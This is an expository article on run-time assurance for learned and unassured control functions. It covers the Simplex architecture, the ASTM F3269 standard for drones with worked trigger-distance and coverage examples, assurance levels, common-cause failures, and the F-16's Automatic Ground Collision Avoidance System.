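# Safety standards that let assured monitors carry unassured learned functions

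## How a monitor can stand in for proof that a learned function is safe

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way to keep a machine safe when nobody has proved that the function controlling it is safe. Engineers let the unproven function control the machine, watch the machine with a simple monitor, and switch control to a simple backup when the machine gets close to danger. The idea dates from the 1990s, but it matters more now because of learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written requirements and code. A learned function can often steer a drone or interpret a road scene better than hand-written software, but the usual methods of proof do not work on it. ASTM F3269 applies run-time assurance to aircraft, ISO 26262 permits a related division of tasks in cars, and UL 4600 calls for the maker of an autonomous vehicle to argue that the whole product is safe.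 Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, raise a similar problem because nobody can verify them line by line either.

### Where the usual proof breaks

A function is "assured" when it has the evidence that the relevant standard requires for the risk involved. For aircraft software, most of that evidence concerns traceability. Engineers start with a requirement on the whole aircraft, such as that a drone must stay inside its permitted area. From this they derive a requirement on the flight computer, such as that it must start braking when the distance to the boundary falls below a certain value, and from that they write a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace the chain down to check that every requirement is implemented, and up to check that all the code serves a requirement.

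Training breaks this chain because the designer of a learned function cannot derive the lowest-level requirements or show that they cover the level above, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The trained network takes the place of those requirements, and it may consist of thousands of numerical weights used in basic arithmetic. An engineer can still trace the software that runs the network, but only as far as the network's definition.

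The upward check, from code back to requirements, is the hardest to apply to a neural network. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, asks for confidence that a program contains no unintended functions. Engineers check for these partly by measuring structural coverage. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test reached, since that code may serve no requirement. This measurement is nearly useless for a neural network, because the code repeats the same multiplication and addition, so a single camera image exercises nearly all of it. Any unintended behavior comes from the weights. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, concluded that neither coverage nor formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) could yet rule out unintended behavior in a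 learned component.

A learned function has training examples instead of a written specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these examples never cover everything because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. In Cofer's project, a network used camera images to guide an aircraft along a taxiway. To provoke unsafe steering, the engineers trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. A reviewer could have read every line of the software without finding this fault.

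Testing alone cannot replace proof that a learned function is safe, at least for airliners. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

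### A drone with a reserve autopilot

Suppose a neural network flies an inspection drone inside a fenced site, steering by camera. Nobody can prove that the drone will never head for the fence, so the builders add an autopilot, written in conventional code, that can only brake and hover. The network is the learned function and the autopilot is the recovery function. A monitor checks each command from the network before it takes effect, and a switch passes on either the network's command or the autopilot's.

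The monitor must act well before the drone reaches the fence. If the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared (all the figures for this drone are invented), then at 20 metres per second it needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. At 35 metres from the fence, it has broken no rule but is certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the recovery function can keep the machine within the rules indefinitely. The monitor must keep the drone inside the safe set, so it checks that the distance to the fence is at least v²/2a.

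The procedure is short:

1. The monitor calculates the position and speed that the network's next command would produce.
2. If that state lies in the safe set, the switch lets the command through.
3. If it does not, the switch discards the command and the autopilot brakes.

The proof is short. The drone starts in a safe state. Any command that gets through leads to another safe state, by step 2. Braking from a safe state also leads to a safe state, because the engineers defined the safe set that way. So the drone never leaves the safe set. This argument does not depend on how the network behaves, so the conclusion holds even if the network is badly trained or later replaced. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

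The proof still depends on the rest of the system, including a correct position reading, brakes that perform as the model predicts in that day's wind, and a working autopilot. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) criticise many published designs for assuming a verified backup and a correct switch, because the guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the backup can be unverified because it only proposes escape manoeuvres. The monitor simulates a complete manoeuvre before it accepts each new command, and keeps the last one that passed. The monitor and its model of the machine must then be proved correct instead of the backup.

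### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, began as a solution to a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output. This did not help, because identical copies share every design error. It also made the software hard to improve. Upgrading a minority of the computers changes nothing, since the rest outvote them, while upgrading the majority lets any new bug determine the output.

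The Simplex architecture pairs programs that behave differently but respect the same safety limits. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote the running control program, inserting whatever bugs they liked. Control never fell below the standard of the trusted program. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacture. Lui Sha summed up the principle in the title of his 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's design as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

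*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses Sha's favourite example, sorting a list. A programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program can rearrange items but cannot add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct and usually fast. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

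*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, uses a small model to show why part of the budget is better spent on a simple backup than on improving the complex program. The probability that a program runs for time t without failure is R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose, as an invented example, that kCt/E is 0.1 when one program receives the whole budget. That program fails about 9.5% of the time. A vote among three different versions, each built on a third of the budget, fails about 17% of the time. If the budget is instead split equally between the complex program and a backup one tenth as complex, both fail in only 0.36% of cases, provided that they fail independently and the switch between them is perfect. The ranking of the first two options depends on the figures, and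 voting beats the single program if the programs are very reliable to begin with, but the simple backup comes out best in either case. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of the 2001 article, likewise treats having a simple, reliable core as more important than the degree of diversity.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote in 2008. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

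### Design time and run time

Design-time assurance must show, before the machine enters service, that a function behaves acceptably for every input it might receive. Run-time assurance replaces this with a much narrower check, repeated many times a second, of whether the next command is acceptable from the present state. For the drone, this check takes one line of arithmetic.

The method reduces performance. A monitor that acts early misses fewer real dangers but interrupts unnecessarily more often, and the right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift doors can reopen needlessly with little harm, whereas an unnecessary manoeuvre in an aircraft disrupts the flight and leads pilots to switch the system off. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, proof methods also tend to underestimate the region from which the backup can recover, which makes the switch take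 control away when it doesn't need to.

One of the FAA's open questions about run-time assurance is why the secondary system is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe behaviour. The answer is easy for the drone, because an autopilot that only hovers cannot do the inspection work. The question is harder to answer where the backup is supposed to do nearly the whole job.

Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned function. They can for a fence at known coordinates. But a monitor for a child stepping into the road must recognise a child, which is the task that called for a learned function in the first place. The National Academies similarly point out that a detector that checks whether a vehicle has left its intended operating conditions will make its own errors if it also relies on machine learning.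 Run-time assurance is therefore strong where a few reliable measurements define danger, but much weaker where recognising danger takes perception or judgement. Engineers use "coverage" to mean the part of the operating range that has both a working monitor and a working recovery function.

### Assurance levels

How much evidence the monitor and the recovery function need depends on what happens if they fail. Standards grade the required rigour by assurance level. Civil aviation uses development (or design) assurance levels (DALs), which depend on the severity of the failure. In cars, ISO 26262 assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on how severe the injury could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well the driver could still avert harm.

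| Rigour | Aviation: DAL and effect of failure | Cars: ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | A: catastrophic | ASIL D |
| | B: hazardous | ASIL C |
| | C: major | ASIL B |
| | D: minor | ASIL A |
| Least strict | E: no safety effect | QM (ordinary quality management only) |

The rows show only the order within each scheme, so a DAL B and an ASIL C are not equivalent. The same failure can also receive different grades in different settings. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause loss of control of a small uncrewed aircraft, but the same failure on a passenger jet would require a much stricter level.

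Aircraft systems combined software of different assurance levels before neural networks were considered for flight. Sha describes flight guidance software that was too complex for its makers to certify above Level C but that sends steering commands to a Level A autopilot. The flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A. Using a learned function under an assured monitor extends this practice, since the function in command may have little or no assurance of its own.

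### The sum behind the method

Whether the stretch is justified comes down to one multiplication:

accident rate = rate of unsafe outputs × probability that the monitor or the recovery function fails, given an unsafe output

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the drone's network issues an unsafe command once in a thousand hours (10⁻³ per hour), and that the monitor and autopilot together fail to handle one unsafe command in ten thousand (a probability of 10⁻⁴). If the two kinds of failure are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident in ten million hours. The drone is then ten thousand times safer than it would be with the network alone, even though nobody has proved anything about the network.

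The first factor, how often the network issues an unsafe command, still matters. A network that issued one every hour would raise the overall rate to 10⁻⁴ per hour, even with the same monitor. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard run-time assurance as adding to some confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

The main difficulty is in the second factor, the probability that the protection fails given an unsafe output, because the fault that caused the output may also defeat the monitor. This is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the network and the monitor both take the drone's position from one satellite receiver, and the receiver drifts by 50 metres. The network steers over the fence, while the monitor calculates that the drone is well inside it. If 1 in 100 unsafe outputs has a shared cause like this, the probability that the protection fails is 0.01 for the shared causes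 plus 0.99 × 0.0001 for the rest, or about 0.0101. The accident rate becomes roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one accident in about 100,000 hours, which is about a hundred times the earlier rate.

Making the monitor ten times more reliable against unrelated faults cuts the accident rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁸, in the independent case, but by less than one per cent in the case with shared causes. To keep shared causes from dominating the original result, the builders must hold them below about 1 in 10,000 unsafe outputs. How much credit a monitor deserves therefore depends on its independence from the function, meaning that no shared cause or interaction could make both fail together.

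Independence is also hard to measure. Testing the monitor alone gives its average failure rate, but the calculation requires its failure rate when the network has already produced an unsafe output. Showing with 95% confidence that shared causes account for fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsafe outputs would take around 30,000 unsafe outputs without a joint failure. At one unsafe output per thousand flight hours, that means 30 million hours. Simulation can produce unsafe outputs much faster, but it includes only the shared causes its builders thought of. Most of the case for independence has to come from examining the design for sensors, power supplies and assumptions that the monitor and network share.

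## ASTM F3269: bounding an unassured function in an unmanned aircraft

ASTM F3269 turns the idea of a reserve autopilot into requirements that a drone maker can design to. ASTM International, an American organisation that publishes voluntary technical standards, first issued it in 2017 and replaced it with a longer edition in 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The standard grew out of NASA research. From 2015 to 2017, NASA engineers fitted small drones with several safety functions at once, including a geofence (a boundary held in software) and a forced-landing system. According to NASA slides, the FAA called this work "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and an ASTM working group then formed to write the design into a standard.

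ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the unassured part a "complex function". A function is complex in this sense if it lacks assurance evidence, whatever its technology. Examples include a neural network, a car component with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, and an industrial part whose source code is unavailable. Even a human pilot can count as one. The "larger system" is whatever the designer has to keep safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues point out in *ASTM F3269* that this is usually the whole aircraft but may be only the propulsion system. They helped write the 2021 edition and described it while ASTM's members were still voting on the draft.

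A designer derives requirements from F3269, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies them there with ordinary engineering methods. The aircraft is not certified directly against the standard. In F3269, "shall" marks mandatory items and "should" marks recommended ones.

### The path of a signal

Suppose the inspection drone carries a camera, a satellite receiver and a magnetic compass. The camera images can go straight to the neural network, because the standard places no requirement on the complex function's inputs. Data for the monitor and the recovery function go through the input manager, an assured component that checks unassured data and passes on only what the other assured parts may rely on.

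The input manager first conditions the data by dropping or flagging values outside their permitted range. For example, a compass heading may arrive as a 32-bit number, which can take over four billion values, but only those from 0 to 360 degrees are valid. The input manager then checks for dynamic consistency, which means checking that independently measured quantities agree under a known model of how the aircraft moves.

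If a satellite receiver drifts by 50 metres, the false position is still plausible, so it passes a range check. The second check, which compares the position with the motion recorded by accelerometers, could expose the error if the drone carries accelerometers and the drift is fast enough to stand out. The standard also lets designers combine several poor sensors or have them vote. It requires the input manager to report the accuracy and delay of everything it passes on, because how early the monitor must act depends on both.

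The network sends its command to the switch. If the monitor inspects commands directly, it also receives a copy through the input manager. Nagarajan and colleagues reported that the working group was still debating this route during the vote, because their draft fed the unassured command straight into the monitor. The published edition removed that direct connection. The switch still receives the command directly, but it only has to forward or block it.

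ASTM F3269 allows the monitor to observe the network's commands, the switch's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or any combination of these. Monitoring the commands gives the earliest warning, but the monitor must predict what each command will do. Monitoring the aircraft's behaviour requires no knowledge of the network, but it reveals a problem only after the aircraft has started to respond.

When the monitor detects that the drone is heading out of its safe state, it selects a recovery function and signals the switch. The switch must accept selections only from the monitor and must connect exactly one source to the aircraft at all times. The recovery function may use only assured data, and its output must be ready when it is selected. The monitor may return control to the network if the danger passes, or select a different recovery function if the first one fails. The standard only recommends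 that a recovery function report to the monitor when it cannot work. A separate rule partly covers this case by requiring the designer to ensure that failures of assured components are detected and handled.

### How much evidence the assured parts need

The input manager, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need assurance. The designer determines the level by starting from the harm that a failure of the complex function could cause. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound a function need the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If the network's function would need level A, all four components must reach level A. The standard's published wording is looser. It requires the level set by the safety assessment of the larger system, and recommends basing that level on the hazards of a complex-function failure.

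The method therefore takes more work as the consequences of failure grow, from a small drone to a passenger jet. It saves the designer effort only if the four components are much simpler than the network.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a paper by NASA researchers, makes recommendations that mostly agree with the 2021 edition of F3269, but it differs notably on what assurance the monitored function itself still needs. F3269 offers run-time assurance for functions that have not gone through conventional assurance. Brat and Pai keep the assurance requirements on the monitored function, because safety has to hold for the integrated aircraft and because assuring the function adds a defence against unforeseen harmful interactions. They also cite ASTM's own advice that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for poor design. They argue that somebody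 has to judge whether the design is poor, and that the assurance objectives are the basis for doing so. Aviation's general safety rules also set a minimum assurance level for a monitored function.

Evidence about the network can also help the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues draw this lesson from a 2016 study of autopilots for small aeroplanes, in which Loyd Hook and others gave partial credit for any assurance work already done on the complex function.

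### How early the monitor must act

ASTM defines two limits. The larger system stays safe within the predefined bounds, such as the fence around the drone's site. The safety monitor trigger threshold lies inside those bounds and marks where the monitor must switch to a recovery function. The network has control inside the threshold, in the "nominal region", and a recovery function takes over in the "recovery region" between the threshold and the bounds.

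A flight can then go one of four ways. The drone may never reach the threshold. It may cross the threshold, recover, and return control to the network. It may cross the threshold and stay in the recovery region for the rest of the flight, which still counts as safe operation. Or it may cross the threshold and then the bounds, which the standard treats as a failure of the run-time assurance system, however badly the network behaved beforehand.

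The distance between the two limits must cover everything from the first sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. The 2017 edition divided the delay before the manoeuvre into the input delay of the sensors and input manager, the decision delay of the monitor and switch, and the delay before the recovery function starts to move the aircraft.

Suppose a drone flies towards its boundary at 20 metres per second (these figures are again invented). The sensors and input manager take 0.2 seconds, the monitor and switch 0.1, and the autopilot another 0.2 before it brakes, for a total of 0.5 seconds. This drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and its position reading may be wrong by 5 metres. The trigger distance is then:

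v × t + v²/2a + error = (20 × 0.5) + 20²/(2 × 4) + 5 = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres

One more second of delay adds 20 metres, so the trigger must move out to 85 metres. If the engineers overlook the extra second and leave the trigger at 65 metres, the drone may actually be only 60 metres from the boundary when the monitor reacts. It would then travel 30 metres before braking begins and cross the boundary at almost 13 metres per second, even if the brakes, the autopilot and the monitor's logic all work as designed.

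The 65-metre trigger distance is a minimum, because it is based on the drone holding a steady speed during the half-second delay. Nobody has proved that the network will do this. If the network can accelerate the drone towards the boundary at 4 metres per second squared during the delay, the drone reaches 22 metres per second and the trigger distance grows to 76 metres. The designer must either use the larger figure or add an assured speed limit.

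Delay also reduces working space. On a site 200 metres wide, a 65-metre trigger on each side leaves a strip 70 metres wide in which the network can fly towards either side at full speed. An 85-metre trigger leaves 30 metres. A threshold that changes with speed recovers much of that space, since at 10 metres per second the original drone needs only 22.5 metres. The standard allows such dynamic thresholds but warns that continual recalculation can be imprecise and may call for an extra safety margin.

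A threshold set too far from the fence causes needless interruptions, so the standard recommends aiming for an acceptable rate of false alarms, but it gives no figure. It also recommends preventing "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. This could happen at the fence if the network steers back towards it each time it regains control. One remedy is to return control only when the drone is well inside the threshold, for example 80 metres from the fence instead of 65.

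### Where the network may fly

A well-placed threshold is useless where the monitor cannot see or the recovery function cannot work. The standard therefore requires the designer to calculate the "RTA system coverage" and to keep the system within it. The designer first lists every operating point that the aircraft can reach, in normal use or otherwise. For each recovery function, the designer then finds the points at which conventional design-time assurance can show that it keeps the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the points at which the same kind of evidence shows that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage D is the overlap:

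D = (all points covered by some recovery function) ∩ (all points covered by some monitor)

For example, a drone's makers might want to fly it from the ground up to 120 metres, in winds of up to 15 metres per second. The drone has two recovery functions. One makes it hover, which works at any height but only in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The other flies a holding circuit, which works in stronger wind but must stay above 40 metres to clear the site's masts. The monitor relies on satellite positioning, and buildings block the signal below 15 metres.

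| Height | Wind up to 10 m/s | Wind of 10 to 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 m | No monitor | No monitor, no recovery |
| 15 to 40 m | Covered | No recovery |
| Above 40 m | Covered | Covered |

Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can deal with such gaps by developing another monitor or recovery function, or by disallowing operation at those points. Radio beacons that give the drone's position near the ground would fill the top left cell. Without them, the assured autopilot has to handle take-off and landing, and the network may take over only above 15 metres, or above 40 metres on windy days. These limits reduce the makers' original plan to the points that have both a monitor and a recovery function.

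The calculation reintroduces design-time proof on a smaller scale, since each region needs conventional evidence. It also depends on knowing the conditions in flight. A drone that cannot measure the wind, for example, cannot detect when it has left the covered region. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that designers check whether the operating conditions assumed during development match the real ones.

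The formula is also weaker than it looks because it does not match monitors to hazards. A given point may have both a fence monitor and a hover function but no protection against a network that flies the drone into a mast. Nagarajan and colleagues state in words a stricter condition, that the monitor at each point must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* recovery function. A careful designer would have to repeat the calculation for each hazard and keep only the points that pass every time.

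### Three designs from the appendices

The appendices of the 2021 edition, which are not mandatory, apply the architecture to very different aircraft. The first covers automatic ground collision avoidance. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three of the others.

Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed a machine-learning autopilot for a piloted aircraft. The autopilot keeps learning in flight, so its behaviour may change between takeoff and landing, and no test before departure could establish how it will behave. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor switches to an assured recovery function. The pilot is a second safeguard and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Vukas designed the system for general aviation, mostly small private aircraft, where certification costs would otherwise make such equipment too expensive.

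Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy based another example on an experimental aircraft that had flown for about two decades. A conventional controller works from a mathematical model of the aircraft, which is never exact. A neural network learns the difference between the model and the real aircraft so that the controller can correct for it. A human safety pilot watches and takes over when the aircraft behaves badly. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as the prevailing practice in test programmes for autonomous vehicles.

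The third example, from Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), concerns ALAADy, a feasibility study of low-altitude cargo delivery. The aircraft would fly over unpopulated areas, where a crash would put few people at risk. A monitor compares the aircraft's position with a geofence, and if the aircraft crosses it, the recovery function ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. The monitor needs no information about how the aircraft's software works. The safe state here may involve losing the aircraft and its cargo, because the aim is to protect people on the ground.

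DLR's recovery function is by far the simplest, but it is available only because the operator accepts the loss of the aircraft. The two examples with pilots raise a question about assurance, because the standard defines a recovery function as assured yet allows a human to act as one. Its appendix on ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unassured function, because a pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated and a licence does not fully address human failure modes. Another appendix uses the pilot as a safeguard. This inconsistency matters less in Vukas's design, where an assured function acts first, than in Kannan's, which relies on the pilot directly. A human also needs time to notice and respond, and in the boundary example each extra second moved the trigger out by 20 metres.

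### What changed between 2017 and 2021

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) was 9 pages long, and its successor was 21. For the revision, the working group wanted to add guidance on monitors and more examples, and to make the requirements performance-based so that designers could meet them in different ways.

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
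|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft | Behaviour of aircraft systems; may also suit parts of piloted aircraft and ground systems |
| Complex function | Software whose effects are hard to predict | Any software or hardware without accepted aviation assurance |
| What the monitor watches | State of the aircraft | Aircraft, network commands, switch output, or a combination |
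| Coverage | No formal definition | Defined by formula; calculation mandatory |
| Separation of the complex function from the assured parts | Mandatory | Recommended |

The 2017 edition dealt with the aircraft's path, but the new edition's wider scope also lets designers bound an engine controller or a program that combines sensor readings. The new edition also aims to let makers upgrade the complex function after initial certification with as few changes to the approval as possible, since the proof does not rely on the network, as with the inspection drone.

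That promise holds only if the bounds, the trigger threshold and the coverage are valid for everything the aircraft can physically do. If the engineers based the 65-metre trigger on the old network's top speed of 20 metres per second, a new network that flies at 25 will need about 96 metres. An upgrade can also make unsafe commands more common. The 2017 edition warned that repeated activation of a recovery function during one flight may indicate that the complex function is not working properly, but the revision dropped this warning from its scope section.

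The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants an independent monitor. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two texts shows that the 2017 edition required makers to partition the complex function from the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. Partitioning keeps a fault in one program from corrupting another, for instance by giving each its own memory and processor time. Makers also had to use a safety analysis that considered common-cause failures to determine what hardware and software separation they needed. The 2021 edition says only that designers "should leverage the concepts of partitioning and modularity".

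The change means the standard's mandatory text gives less protection against common-cause failures, although it fits the move towards performance-based requirements, and a safety assessment may still require a designer to separate the parts. Brat and Pai are stricter, and recommend that no condition that causes the monitored system to fail should also disable the monitor or the backup.

### Choices left to the designer

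The standard specifies what a monitor must achieve but not how to build it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the working group kept to higher-level requirements and considered implementation outside its task. This matters little for a geofence, but Cofer's doubt about whether a monitor can be simpler than the learned function applies wherever recognising danger requires perception. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) extend that doubt to the switching logic, which generally has to decide under uncertainty and may itself need a complex function. F3269 formally excludes that outcome by requiring an assured monitor, but it gives the designer no method for building one.

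The 2021 edition lets a designer divide the safety monitor into subfunctions, each with its own hazard or part of the operating range, but their recommendations can conflict. For example, if a drone nears its fence just as its battery runs low over a road, the fence monitor might recommend hovering while the battery monitor recommends landing at once, which would put the drone in traffic. The standard requires an "arbitrator" inside the safety monitor to choose between them, so that the switch always receives one selection. It also requires a priority scheme for choosing among the available recovery functions, and suggests picking the one with the lowest-risk outcome.

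The designer decides how to rank the risks. The NASA project behind the 2017 edition used a set of rules, which its engineers called a "moral compass", to determine when safety should override the mission and when protecting human life should override saving the aircraft. Such rules are harder to implement in assured software than to state, because the arbitrator must estimate the risk of each option within a fraction of a second. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as monitors are added, so, for example, four monitors can disagree in six different pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues named arbitration between multiple monitors and recovery functions as a subject for further research. Brat and Pai listed configurations with several levels of monitors and backups among the gaps in their recommendations.

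The standard also excludes the integration of hardware and software, which designers must consider separately. A monitor can meet every requirement on its logic even if it shares a processor or power supply with the network. The aircraft's wider safety assessment has to address whether one electrical fault could disable both.

### Standing with the authorities

F3269-21 was still the current edition in March 2026, when ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness* page listed it as active. The page showed proposed revisions for eight of the subcommittee's sixteen other active standards but none for F3269-21.

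Aviation authorities do not have to accept a design because it follows a standard published by ASTM. In the SHEPHERD project, a consortium working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined whether industry standards could help drone makers show that they meet European rules. The project's *D4.3 Final Report* (Ducci, 2024) lists F3269-21 among the 47 standards compared with more than 550 requirements. Together, the standards fully covered 19% of the requirements and partly covered another 28%, while 43% had no suitable standard. These totals do not show how well F3269-21 covered the requirements. EASA planned to use the detailed results as a starting point for its own guidance, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not bind the agency.

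In the United States, FAA staff helped write the 2021 edition, which is a sign of interest but not approval. According to that edition, no accepted formal guidance then existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Brat and Pai wrote their 2023 recommendations to inform such guidance, with the FAA as a main audience. Neither their report nor SHEPHERD's records an authority accepting F3269 as sufficient evidence of safety. Without such general acceptance, a maker has to agree with the authority on how far the standard will count for a particular aircraft and operation.

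## Automatic ground collision avoidance and flight tests with learned pilots

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance in ordinary service since September 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. When Auto GCAS detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues count it as run-time assurance, although it monitors a human pilot rather than a learned function. Its record provides much evidence about monitors and recovery functions, but less about what happens when a neural network is flying the aircraft.

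The system is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or a blackout in a hard turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had already tried six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

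### How the system recovers an aircraft

Auto GCAS runs as software in the F-16's existing computers and works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the system finds the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately.
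4. If that path is about to meet the terrain profile, the system sounds a warning, shows converging arrows on the pilot's display and takes control.
5. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
6. It then gives control back to the pilot.

The third step matters because the height needed for a recovery varies greatly. Suppose an aircraft at 390 knots pulls up at 5 g, which leaves a net upward acceleration of 4 g after subtracting gravity. If we ignore the roll and any change of speed, the aircraft loses r(1 − cos γ) in height, where γ is the dive angle and r = v²/4g is about 3,400 feet. The loss is about 50 feet from a 10-degree dive, but nearly 1,700 feet from a 60-degree dive. A fixed trigger altitude high enough for the steep dive would interrupt every low-level flight. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude, and adopted only the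 recovery manoeuvres from Auto GCAS.

### Why the system acts so late

To set the trigger, the engineers had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore designed the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who is flying deliberately has normally pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes. *Fighter Sweep*, a military aviation site, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots, and its writer had not met one who disliked the system.

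A late trigger leaves little room for error. A fighter in a steep dive can descend at 640 feet per second, which means it loses 160 feet in a quarter of a second. The combined errors in the map, the position and the predicted path must stay within that margin. Auto GCAS can trigger this late because the ground does not move and engineers know very precisely how an F-16 pulls up.

The pilot can help with the recovery. The first pilot saved by the system also pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The pilot can also override the system, so the monitored function can override its monitor. This is reasonable for a pilot, who may know something that the map does not include, but a monitor that a neural network could override could not be relied on to protect against the network's errors.

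### Saves and misses

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters. If those pull-ups were representative and independent, we can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 activations. That is strong evidence by the standards of a flight test, but well short of the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the imaginary drone's monitor and autopilot.

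In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That was the fourth save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives a later total of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The laboratory's highest count, on its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system remains in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen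 work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

These numbers are plausible given the earlier accident rate. There were 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, while the first ten saves came at about 1.7 a year, although fleet size and flying hours differed between the two periods. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of controlled flights into terrain. The saves alone are not enough to confirm that percentage, because they are reported without a matching count of dives in which the system should have acted but did not.

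Some pilots died in aircraft that did not yet have the system. In April 2018 a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost consciousness during a practice flight. According to Air Combat Command's accident report, the jet was about 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at about 640 feet per second when the pilot stopped controlling it. Roughly two seconds later it passed 2,300 feet, below which recovery was impossible. The pilot began to pull up five seconds after control inputs stopped, one second before impact, and the safety officer's radio call to recover came just as the jet hit the ground. An Air Force statement quoted in *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* (2018), an online discussion among pilots, said that the team's jets were due to receive Auto GCAS that November.

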